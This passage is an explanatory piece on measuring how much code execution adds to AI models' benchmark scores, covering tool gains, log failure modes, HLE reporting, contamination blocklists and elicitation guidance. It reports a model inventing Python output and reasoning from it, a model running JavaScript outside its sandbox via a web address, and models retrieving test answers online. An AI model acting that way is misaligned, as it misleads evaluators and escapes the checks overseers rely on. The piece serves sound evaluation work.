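On research problems, arithmetic seems to cause a smaller share of the failures. With Python, GPT-4's gain on SciBench equals 18% of the questions it had got wrong in text, while GPT-5's gain on the CritPt challenges equals 5% of its wrong answers. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts also differ. But it fits the public CritPt challenge, where code helped a great deal once GPT-5 had worked out what to compute. On most of the other challenges, it evidently didn't work that out.

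The gain for a current frontier model on such problems could be larger or smaller than GPT-5's. A model that sets up more problems correctly has more chances to benefit from running a program, but it may also need one less often. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 35.7% without tools, so it has room to gain many times as much as GPT-5 did.

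## What the code contributes and how it goes wrong

Two models can gain the same number of points from Python while using it for different things. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took competition mathematics problems that their model TRICE-30B had solved and had Gemini 3 Flash assign the code in each solution one main purpose: computing small cases to find a pattern, searching through many possibilities, doing a calculation the model had set up, or checking a result it had derived. Looking for patterns and searching were more common than calculation.

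Competition problems encourage this because many of them are about whole numbers and arrangements. Physics questions more often end in an equation to solve, so it helps to distinguish solving equations numerically from doing plain arithmetic.

| Use of code | Physics example | What code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The binding energy of a helium-4 nucleus, from the small difference between its mass and the mass of its parts | The full masses give 28.3 MeV. Rounding them to three decimals gives 27.9 |
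| Solving an equation numerically | The wavelength at which a hot body radiates most, which depends on x = 5(1 − e⁻ˣ) | Repeated guesses settle at x = 4.965 |
| Searching over cases | The lowest energy of 20 magnetic spins, each up or down, with irregular forces between them | A program can try all 2²⁰ (about a million) arrangements |
| Exploring small instances | The resistance of a long ladder of 1-ohm resistors | Ladders with one to four sections give 2, 5/3, 13/8 and 34/21 ohms, which suggests a pattern |
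| Checking a derived result | A formula for how much longer a pendulum's period gets when it swings widely | At 0.5 radians the formula gives a factor of 1.0156, and a simulation gives 1.0159 |

In the ladder example, the program's output shows that the fractions are built from Fibonacci numbers and converge, and the model then has to find the limit. Adding one more section to an endless ladder doesn't change its resistance, so R = 1 + R/(1 + R), which gives R = 1.618 ohms. The program never prints this value, so someone reading the log could easily conclude that the code was irrelevant.

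Checking an answer with code is only useful if the code doesn't repeat the original mistake. One of Cheng and colleagues' problems is to count the different necklaces that can be made from 16 red and blue beads with no three consecutive beads of the same colour, where necklaces that match after turning or flipping count as one. Qwen3-30B-Thinking first worked in text and got 2420/32 = 75.625, which can't be right because the count must be a whole number. It then ran a single program that contained the same wrong assumptions and rounded the result down to 75, which it gave as its answer.

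TRICE-30B, which Cheng and colleagues had trained from that model, used Python for the individual counts and got 88, the right answer. It then listed all 2,206 permitted colourings, grouped the equivalent ones and got 88 again. The second method didn't depend on the formula behind the first, so their agreement was good evidence that 88 was correct.

### How training on tools changes the text score

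The original Qwen3 models almost never called Python, but offering it lowered their scores. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 66.0% in text and 58.0% with Python available, although its average number of calls rounded to 0.00. Bad code can't explain an 8-point drop when the model ran almost none, so the prompt or the format of the tool description probably disturbed its reasoning. A negative tool gain with almost no calls is the sign of this problem.

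To teach the Qwen3 models to use Python, Cheng and colleagues collected worked solutions from gpt-oss-120b. They kept problems on which gpt-oss-120b did much better with Python than without, because those solutions were the most likely to contain useful code. They fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on these solutions, then trained them on 4,325 difficult problems, both with and without Python, rewarding only correct answers.

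The choice of training solutions made a large difference to the text score. These are the BeyondAIME results for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

| Version of the model | Text only | With Python | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.3% | 50.3% | −4.0 |
| Fine-tuned only on solutions with Python | 34.1% | 53.5% | +19.4 |
| Fine-tuned on a mix of Python and text solutions | 49.0% | 53.0% | +4.0 |
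| After the full training (TRICE-4B) | 58.5% | 71.3% | +12.8 |

The version in the second row gains the most from Python but is the worst of the three trained versions. Fine-tuning raised its score with Python by about 3 points and lowered its text-only score by 20, so the gain comes almost entirely from the lower text-only score. Even with Python, it scored slightly lower than the original model did without it. In the text-only run, 44% of its answers hit the token limit, compared with none before fine-tuning.

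A tool gain can therefore look impressive because the model has become bad at working without the tool. The scores with and without the tool show whether this has happened, especially if they can be compared with those of an earlier version of the model.

Better text reasoning can also be mistaken for a gain from the tool. TRICE-4B with Python scored 17 points higher than the original model in text, but 4 of those points come from better text reasoning, so the tool gain is only 13 points. On FrontierScience, a test of expert-level science, TRICE-4B scored 42.0% with Python and the original model scored 27.5% without it. The improvement is striking for a model trained only on mathematics problems, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from running code.

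How often a model calls Python is also a poor guide to how well it uses Python. When Cheng and colleagues were choosing a model to learn from, they found that gpt-oss-120b called Python on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%, but the two models scored within about a point of each other on three competition benchmarks.

### Whether the program has to run

Writing a program may help a model even if nobody runs it, because the model has to spell out each step. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, using a logic puzzle in which the amount of computation can grow while the method stays the same.

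The model has to find a hidden formula one term at a time. It gets the terms found so far and 32 new examples, each a row of zeros and ones with a result. It has to work out what the known terms contribute to each result, remove that, and find which three of 12 inputs explain the rest. A random guess is right once in 220 tries. On average, half of the known terms are active in each example, so across the 32 examples the model has to evaluate about 240 active terms when 15 terms are known, and about 2,000 when 127 are known.

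| Known terms | GPT-5.6-Sol, text | GPT-5.6-Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, text | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts with code ended in server errors. Both models could evidently use the method, because they solved most of the short versions in text. They failed when it required far more steps, as GPT-5 seems to have done on the public CritPt challenge.

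Koplow and colleagues then tested whether having a program helps a model that cannot run it. They first let two smaller models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, solve a step with 31 known terms by running code. They kept the entire conversation, including the working program and its output, but told each model that it could no longer run code. Then they gave it new examples and asked for the next term.

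Accuracy fell to 0.2% for the smaller model and 0.4% for the larger one, in 500 trials each, where chance is about 0.45%. Letting the models revise their answers three times didn't help either. The benefit of code on this puzzle therefore came from running it, not from seeing a good program or having more turns to think.

The experiment is limited, though, because both models were already close to chance in text at this length, which left little accuracy for the old program to preserve. With fewer known terms, the program might have worked as a plan that the model could follow by hand. Any slip also makes the puzzle answer wrong, while a physics answer can still be correct after a small arithmetic error if it stays within the tolerance.

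When Guo and colleagues tested DeepEyesV2, removing the output of the model's code changed comparatively few results. The two findings are compatible because the value of running code depends on how much there is to compute. Most of the questions in this test were solvable without tools, but nobody can reliably do 2,000 logical operations in prose.

At 31 known terms, running code raised average token use by at most about 35%, and the 30B model often used fewer tokens with code than without. With 127 known terms, the 30B model often needed only one call. The 4B model needed several rounds of fixing its program, so a strict limit on calls would have made code look much less useful for that model.

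### When "with tools" includes more than Python

Many published scores come from models that had several tools at once. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, tested models on 44 kinds of newly generated puzzles, from sums and averages to Sudoku. They compared runs without tools, with code execution alone, and with code, a calculator and web search together:

| Model and difficulty | No tools | Code only | All tools |
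|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, easy | 88.4% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5, hard | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-nano, easy | 58.3% | 71.8% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, hard | 22.3% | 48.7% | 69.8% |

For GPT-5, code accounts for most of the improvement, but GPT-5-nano gained another 24 points on the easy questions when it also had the other tools. Srivastava and colleagues found that web search added only 0.3% on these puzzles, so the calculator probably made most of the difference. Since Python can do anything a calculator can, GPT-5-nano could in principle have answered these questions with code. Its code-only score therefore seems to understate what it could do with an easier tool.

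The paper's leaderboard may also mix scores obtained with and without tools. On the hard puzzles, GPT-5 scores 71.7% and gpt-oss-120b scores 59.4%, a 12-point lead for GPT-5. According to a note, the GPT-5 family's results include tools, but there is no mention of tools for gpt-oss-120b. If gpt-oss-120b had none, the fair comparison is with GPT-5's score without tools, 50.3%, which puts gpt-oss-120b 9 points ahead.

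The label "with tools" can be even more misleading for science questions. *Science Edge Evaluation*, by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), has 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science. Most require reading a figure, such as a spectrum or a microscope image. The researchers ran eleven models with and without tools. In the runs with tools, ten models could use web search and code, but Gemini 4 Argon had only search.

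All eleven scored higher with tools. The gains ranged from a single question for GPT-6 Astra (599 to 600 right answers) to 99 questions for Qwen3.8 Flash (409 to 508). Han and colleagues then looked at every answer that had changed between a model's two runs. An AI model proposed an explanation from the logs, and experts in the field reviewed it. They attributed 708 corrections and 250 regressions to the tools, and were able to sort 706 of the corrections by what the tool had done:

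| What the tool did | Corrections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a fact | 340 | 48.2% |
| Analysed an image with code | 263 | 37.3% |
| Confirmed information through search | 74 | 10.5% |
| Computed something with code | 29 | 4.1% |

Models that could run code gave more than 11,000 answers, but only 29 corrections came from computation. The models had mostly looked things up or measured pictures, so a reader who saw eleven higher scores "with tools" might wrongly conclude that they had become better at calculation. Switching off web search wouldn't fully solve this, because computation was responsible for only a tenth of the 292 corrections that involved code.

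These shares come from questions about interpreting evidence, few of which needed a long calculation. Computation would surely account for a larger share on SciBench or CritPt. The result is a reason to check what the tools did on a particular benchmark, but it doesn't measure how useful Python is in science.

The attributions look fairly credible overall. Another 442 corrections and 431 regressions had no clear connection to a tool, and these almost cancel out, as one would expect if most were due to chance. GPT-6 Astra is an exception. The reviewers credited tools with 42 of its corrections and blamed them for 20 of its regressions, but among the changes they didn't link to a tool, it had 32 regressions and only 11 corrections. Such an uneven split is unlikely to be chance. Either the reviewers credited the tools too readily, or something else about the tool run made the model worse, as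 seems to have happened to Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

The choice of questions also matters. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) wanted *TIDE-Bench* to contain questions where tools could help, so they selected from each of several large datasets the 500 questions that were hardest for Qwen3-4B without tools. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, this lowered the model's score from 0.44 to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found that tools helped more consistently on tasks that involve looking things up, while turning a mathematical problem faithfully into code remained difficult.

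Keeping only the questions a model failed in text reduces the amount of testing, but it can also produce an apparent gain when the tool doesn't help. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 questions in text. It fails about 50 of them in the first run. If an evaluator keeps only those 50 and runs the model again with the tool, it will get about 25 right even if the tool has no effect. The evaluator therefore needs a fresh text-only run on the selected questions as the baseline.

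### How code goes wrong, and how this looks in a log

Han and colleagues sorted 247 regressions, cases where tools did harm, by cause. In 48% of them, the model gave a tool's result too much weight compared with the evidence in the question, often because it trusted something it had found online. In another 25%, it chose an unsuitable method or search. Misread outputs and faulty code caused 17%, and endless checking or repetition caused 11%. Most of these cases would leave no error message in the log.

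The same is true of most of these failures in numerical physics:

| What goes wrong | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code for the wrong physics | A solid ball rolls down from a height of 1 m. The program computes √(2gh) = 4.43 m/s, which ignores the ball's rotation. The right speed is 3.74 m/s | A clean run. The mistake is in the reasoning before the call or in the first formula |
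| Unit error | A program combines an activation energy of 50 kJ/mol with a gas constant in joules. It finds that a reaction speeds up by 0.07% between 298 K and 308 K, when it should be 93% | Bare numbers without units, and a result that barely responds to something important |
| Unstable numerics | The relativistic formula (γ − 1)mc² gives a 1 kg object at 1 m/s an energy of 0 J instead of 0.5 J, because Python rounds γ to exactly 1 | An exact zero, an infinity, `nan` (not a number), or a result that depends on the step size |
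| Brute force where a formula exists | A program simulates 10,000 photons to find how many pass through a layer that absorbs half of them | Random numbers, long loops or timeouts |
| Trusting bad output | The necklace program prints 75 after the model has derived 75.625 | An odd result, followed directly by the final answer |
| Endless calling | The model sends the same failing program again and again | Nearly identical calls and no final answer |
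| Claiming to have run code | The model writes a program and then makes up what it printed | Output in the model's own text, with no matching result from the sandbox |

The log of a single run isn't always enough to reveal an error. Suppose a program simulates a mass on a spring with Euler's method, which calculates each step from the position and velocity at its start. Every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is the angular frequency and Δt is the step length. With ωΔt = 0.1, the energy is 87% too high after one full oscillation (about 63 steps), but the output still looks reasonable. Halving the step reduces the error to 37%, and this large change shows that the first result was unreliable. An evaluator can rerun a suspicious program in this way without involving the model.

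A second run also shows that the photon simulation is imprecise. With 10,000 photons, the estimated share has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, which is 1% of the right answer. If the marking tolerance is 1%, a correct simulation will fail about a third of the time. The model's physics was right here, but its method wasn't reliably precise enough for the question.

Cheng and colleagues document an extreme case of endless calling from early in training. The problem was to count the regions into which ten planes divide space. After some sensible calls, the model tried to use a SciPy function but called a tool that didn't exist. The harness returned "Unknown tool". The model inferred that SciPy might be missing, imported it again successfully, and repeated the wrong call. It continued this cycle for more than 80 calls, then listed combinations of planes in text until it ran out of tokens.

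A harness can detect repeated failing calls by comparing each call with the previous few. After three identical failures, it could send the model a message that repeating the call won't help, or end the question and record the reason.

Cheng and colleagues also recorded a model inventing the output of code. The model had been fine-tuned only on solutions with Python, but was answering in text with no sandbox. The problem was about which whole numbers one can make by adding and subtracting a fixed number of powers of 2. The model wrote a program to test whether four powers are enough to make 31, then made up a list of results and the word "False", and reasoned from this output as if Python had printed it.

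The invented result was wrong, because 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 31. Running the program properly would have contradicted the model's supposed pattern. Instead, the model invented a second result that fitted the pattern, did the same for larger cases, and eventually repeated one meaningless line more than 1,500 times until it reached the 81,920-token limit.

An evaluator who reads only the model's text may miss fabricated program output, since it can look just like real output. The harness records what the sandbox returned, so a script can flag any answer that mentions program output when the model made no call. If the model did make calls, the script can search for quoted results that the sandbox never returned.

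Li and colleagues automate a related check with a measure called "tool supportedness", which checks whether the final answer is grounded in what the tools returned. For mathematics, equal numbers count as a match even if they are written differently. This is an easy way to find answers worth reading, but it makes mistakes in both directions. It would accept the necklace answer of 75, because the faulty program did print 75. It might reject 1.618 ohms for the resistor ladder, even though the model used the program's output to find it.

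## Reporting a score and reading a published one

Han and colleagues had the logs, so they could tell how little their models gained from computation. Readers of a published score usually have only two percentages and, at best, a few lines about the settings.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, and AI companies often publish two scores on it, one without tools and one with them. In April 2026, Anthropic released a system card, a document about a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The card reports 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The 7.9-point difference is about 198 questions.

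This gain can't be credited to Python alone, because the model in the run with tools could search the web and fetch pages as well as execute code. It also had "programmatic tool calling", which lets a program written by the model call the other tools. One block of Python could therefore run twenty searches and filter the results, so separating the effect of code from that of search would be hard even with the log.

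The token budget may also have contributed. With tools, the model could use up to 3 million tokens because the harness compacted the conversation every 50,000 tokens. Anthropic doesn't mention a similar extension for the run without tools.

Separating Python from search takes four runs. Here are invented scores for one model:

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| No Python | 56% | 62% |
| Python | 59% | 63% |

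Python adds 3 points on its own but only 1 point on top of search, because the model can solve some questions with either tool. If a company published only the 56% and the 63%, readers couldn't calculate either gain. GPT-5's CritPt results are more useful here because they include a run with code alone.

Figures for other companies' models often come with even less information:

| Model | No tools | With tools | Difference | Tools | Token budget with tools | Grader |
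|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | Search, page fetching, code | 3 million, with compaction | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | Search, restricted page fetching, code | 1 million, no compaction | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

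Only the first row comes entirely from the developer's own system card. Vellum, a company that sells software for building AI products, copied the Fable 5.1 scores from Anthropic's announcement, and the settings come from Anthropic's September system card. R&D World (2026) took the GPT-5.5 scores from OpenAI's launch materials, and Anthropic took the Gemini scores from Google's publications or a leaderboard. Both copied tables give the settings only as "with tools", so a reader would have to find the original settings before comparing the four differences. The table leaves out newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic presents in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

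In the two Claude rows, the newer model, Fable 5.1, scored 4.1 points higher than Mythos Preview without tools but only 0.3 points higher with them. Between the two tests, Anthropic cut the token limit to a third, stopped compacting the conversation, restricted page fetching and blocked more websites. Any of these changes could have lowered Fable 5.1's score with tools, so the smaller gap may not mean that tools help it less.

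### Keeping the model from finding the answers

HLE's questions and answers are online, so Anthropic blocks known sources of them in the search and fetch tools. The software converts a page's address to lowercase, removes the slashes, and checks whether the result contains any pattern on a blocklist.

The April list had about 40 patterns. They covered whole sites, such as Hugging Face and several homework-help services, as well as individual papers and forum posts. The list in Anthropic's September card has more than 70. The additions include copies of Hugging Face, web archives and a translation service, all of which can show a blocked page under a different address. Any such list probably has gaps, and blocking all of Hugging Face also removes plenty of legitimate material.

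Transcript review is meant to catch what the blocklist misses. Claude Opus 4.6 read every Mythos Preview transcript and flagged those in which Mythos Preview seemed to have retrieved an answer from a source about HLE. Anthropic then marked the confirmed cases as wrong. This could slightly understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those questions without the retrieved answer. Blocking the page and running the question again would be fairer, though more expensive.

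Neither measure helps if the model memorised answers in training. Memorised answers raise the score without tools and leave less room for tools to improve it. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Mythos Preview got 24.0% right with no tools and no thinking. Some of those replies contained deduction, so Anthropic considers 15.1%, the share the model answered correctly in short replies, a better upper limit on memorisation.

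A model might still run code in a "search only" run if its fetch tool is unrestricted. In internal tests, Anthropic found that a model could put its own JavaScript into a web address and have a public service execute it outside the sandbox. Anthropic's new fetch tool therefore opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

### When Python is the only tool added

In NVIDIA's test of gpt-oss-120b on the AIME mathematics competition, Python was the only addition, and accuracy rose by 2.5 points. That is 12 more correct answers out of 480, on a set of 30 questions, though it could also be reported as 43% fewer errors. The score without Python was already about 94%, so no tool could have added more than about 6 points.

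A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, and Anthropic now describes AIME as saturated. A small gain from Python on such a test is weak evidence that Python is of little use to the model, because few errors are left to fix. Those errors may also be unusual, for instance because the problem is hard to set up or the reference answer is wrong.

ArXivMath, a set of 49 problems from recent mathematics papers, has nearly the same difficulty. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with tools it doesn't name, over four attempts per problem. Those scores are 179 and 184 correct answers out of 196. A single problem that the model never solved without tools and always solved with them would account for four of the five extra correct answers.

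Tests with images leave more room. Here the tools were a Python sandbox and a tool for cropping the image:

| Test | Model | No tools | Python and cropping | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA (figures from biology papers) | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.7% | 89.0% | 9.3 |
| FigQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.5% | 75.1% | 16.6 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | Claude Mythos Preview | 86.1% | 93.2% | 7.1 |
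| CharXiv Reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.9% | 17.4 |
| Chartography (specialised charts) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 |

These gains are large, and web search can't explain them. But they probably come mostly from enlarging and measuring parts of an image, so they are a poor guide to what Python adds on text-only physics questions. Tools can also narrow the gap between models' scores. Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 13 points on Chartography without tools and by about 3 with them.

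The grader can also affect the two runs differently. Anthropic found that its previous judging model for FigQA and CharXiv, Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes failed to give a properly formatted verdict, particularly after a long record of tool use. This lowered scores for reasons unrelated to the answers. Anthropic switched to a newer judge and retested its earlier models. Someone who compared an old score with tools to a new one could easily mistake the effect of changing the judge for an improvement in the model.

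### Equal conditions or the best conditions

Artificial Analysis wants to compare models, so its first principle is to test them all "under identical conditions", with consistent prompts, temperatures and marking. It runs HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 HLE questions, without tools, using HLE's official prompt and GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. For a test on long PDF files, it extracts the text itself instead of using each company's document reader, so that differences between the readers don't affect the comparison. Some conditions still differ between models, because it follows a developer's recommended temperature and lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows.

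Fixed conditions make a result easy to check. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5, and the public leaderboard lists 51.8% with the same harness. Anthropic also kept the official prompt for FrontierCode, a coding test, even though asking for brevity had reduced the unrequested edits that lowered Fable 5.1's score.

Fixed conditions can understate a model's ability, and can do so more for some models than for others. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the standard time limits, and 92.1% when Anthropic used corrected tasks and raised the limits to four hours. With the same changes, GPT-5.4 went from 68.3% to 75.3%, so Mythos Preview's lead grew from about 14 points to 17. The corrected tasks may explain part of the gains, but the standard test had understated both models.

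Safety filters can have a similar effect. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on HLE in an independent test despite refusing 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as wrong, the model got about 58% of the other questions right, which is close to the 57.8% that Vellum lists from Anthropic. But Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with a fallback that could send refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 answered them, refusals explain less of the difference between the two scores, and some of the right answers came from Opus 4.8.

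Evaluators who want to know what a model could do have good reason to adapt the test conditions to it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published example guidelines for this in 2024. Their purpose is to estimate what someone could get out of a model with moderate further work on prompts, tools or training. METR therefore recommends "the best available scaffolding + tooling", where scaffolding is roughly what this reference calls a harness. At a minimum, the model should have a chain of thought, a command line and some way to handle long tasks.

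UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* takes a similar approach and lists access to a Python interpreter among its techniques. It cites research in which elicitation improved models by as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. If effects of that size are common, testing with a plain prompt and no tools could badly understate a risk.

METR recommends improving the set-up on practice tasks first, and treating failures according to how easy they are to fix:

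| Kind of failure | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The prompt gives the wrong syntax for calling a tool | Fix it, even during the final test, and rerun the task or count it as a success |
| Tradeoff | The model does arithmetic in its head when it could have used code | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, or treat it as spurious |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but let failures in the final test stand |

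A rule that makes the model use code instead of mental arithmetic more often may cause trouble on other kinds of task. That is much less of a concern on a benchmark made up only of numerical questions, where encouraging Python is an easy way to reduce mental arithmetic.

Counting a spurious failure as a success can make sense when testing whether a model might be dangerous. Doing so when measuring the gain from Python would distort the result, because malformed Python calls occur only in the run with Python. An evaluator measuring that gain should fix the fault and run the question again.

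Tuned conditions make the score depend on the evaluator's effort. If a company spends a month tuning the set-up for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, the difference between the scores partly reflects the extra tuning time. Even without such bias, scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. In Anthropic's summary table, GPT-5.4's 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes from OpenAI's specialised harness, while the other models used a common one, and Anthropic calls the comparison inexact.

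The guidance is also uncertain. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it published them. UK AISI says current elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

METR proposes some checks that make a tuned score more believable. The evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team should then try to find one. If the score is much higher on the practice tasks than on the final test, the evaluators may have fitted the set-up too closely to the practice tasks.

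Fixed conditions are better for ranking models, and tuned conditions are better for finding out whether a model could do a task. An evaluator who can run both should publish both scores, along with the number of prompt revisions and the time spent on each model. If tuning raises a score from 40% to 70%, the first score was no evidence that the model couldn't solve the questions it missed. A score that rises only to 42% after a week of serious tuning is much stronger evidence that the model can't solve the rest.

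### A template for reporting

The following report is for an invented model called Larch-2. It gives the details a reader needs to interpret the score and another evaluator needs to repeat the test.

```
Model:           Larch-2, version of 3 October 2026, high reasoning effort
Questions:       240 unpublished physics questions, numerical answers

Text only:       61.5% (590 of 960 answers)
With Python:     72.0% (691 of 960 answers)
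Gain:            10.5 points
95% interval:    6.2 to 14.8 points, paired by question

Tools:           Python 3.12 with NumPy, SciPy and SymPy
                 Persistent session, 60 seconds per call, 2 GB of memory
                 No network access and no other tools

Python prompt:   "Solve the problem. Use the python tool for numerical
                 steps. End with 'Final answer:' and a number in SI units."
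Text prompt:     "Solve the problem in writing. You can't run code.
                 End with 'Final answer:' and a number in SI units."
Prompt tuning:   3 revisions on 60 other questions

Call frequency:  83% of attempts, with an average of 2.6 calls per attempt
Budget:          64,000 output tokens in both runs; at most 20 calls
Budget stops:    Text 38 of 960, Python 11 of 960, all marked wrong

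Attempts:        4 per question in each run, averaged (mean@4)
Grader:          Script with 1% relative tolerance
                 Two physicists checked every answer that changed
```

Across the 240 questions, the difference between Larch-2's average with Python and its average in text had a standard deviation of 0.34, so the standard error is 0.34/√240, or about 2.2 points.

The text run hit its limit more often, and readers can use the line on budget stops to check how much this could matter. Even if all 38 stopped answers had been right, the text score would have been 65.4%, and Python would still have added 6.6 points.

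Each missing line makes some conclusion impossible:

| Missing line | What a reader can't conclude |
|---|---|
| Score without Python | How much of the 72.0% the model could have achieved unaided |
| Tool list | That the gain came from running code rather than from search or another tool |
| Exact prompt | Whether the model was free to skip Python, or whether a different instruction explains another evaluator's result |
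| Call frequency | Whether a small gain means that Python didn't help or that the model rarely used it |
| Budget and budget stops | That the gain isn't due to unfinished text answers |
| Attempts | Whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best of several tries |
| Grader | Whether the score is comparable with one that used a different tolerance or judge |
| Interval | That the gain, or a lead over another model, is more than chance |

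Small details in these lines can matter. Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publication, changing "a 1M token limit" for one test to "an unlimited token budget". The choice of judge can matter even more. For DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic notes that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' order. Readers can therefore trust a ranking from one judge, but they can't compare scores from different judges.

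An interval also applies only to the wording that the evaluator used. A report meant to rank two models should include the spread of scores across different wordings.

For Mythos Preview on HLE, Anthropic reports both scores, the tools, the token limit for the run with tools and the grader, and by default it averaged five trials. Its description of the test doesn't include the prompts, how often the model called the tools or how many attempts ran out of budget. It also gives no confidence interval, but with 2,500 questions the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.4 points, even treating the runs as independent. The 7.9-point difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and the combination of search, code and a larger budget evidently helped. A run with code alone would be needed to measure how much of the gain came from Python.
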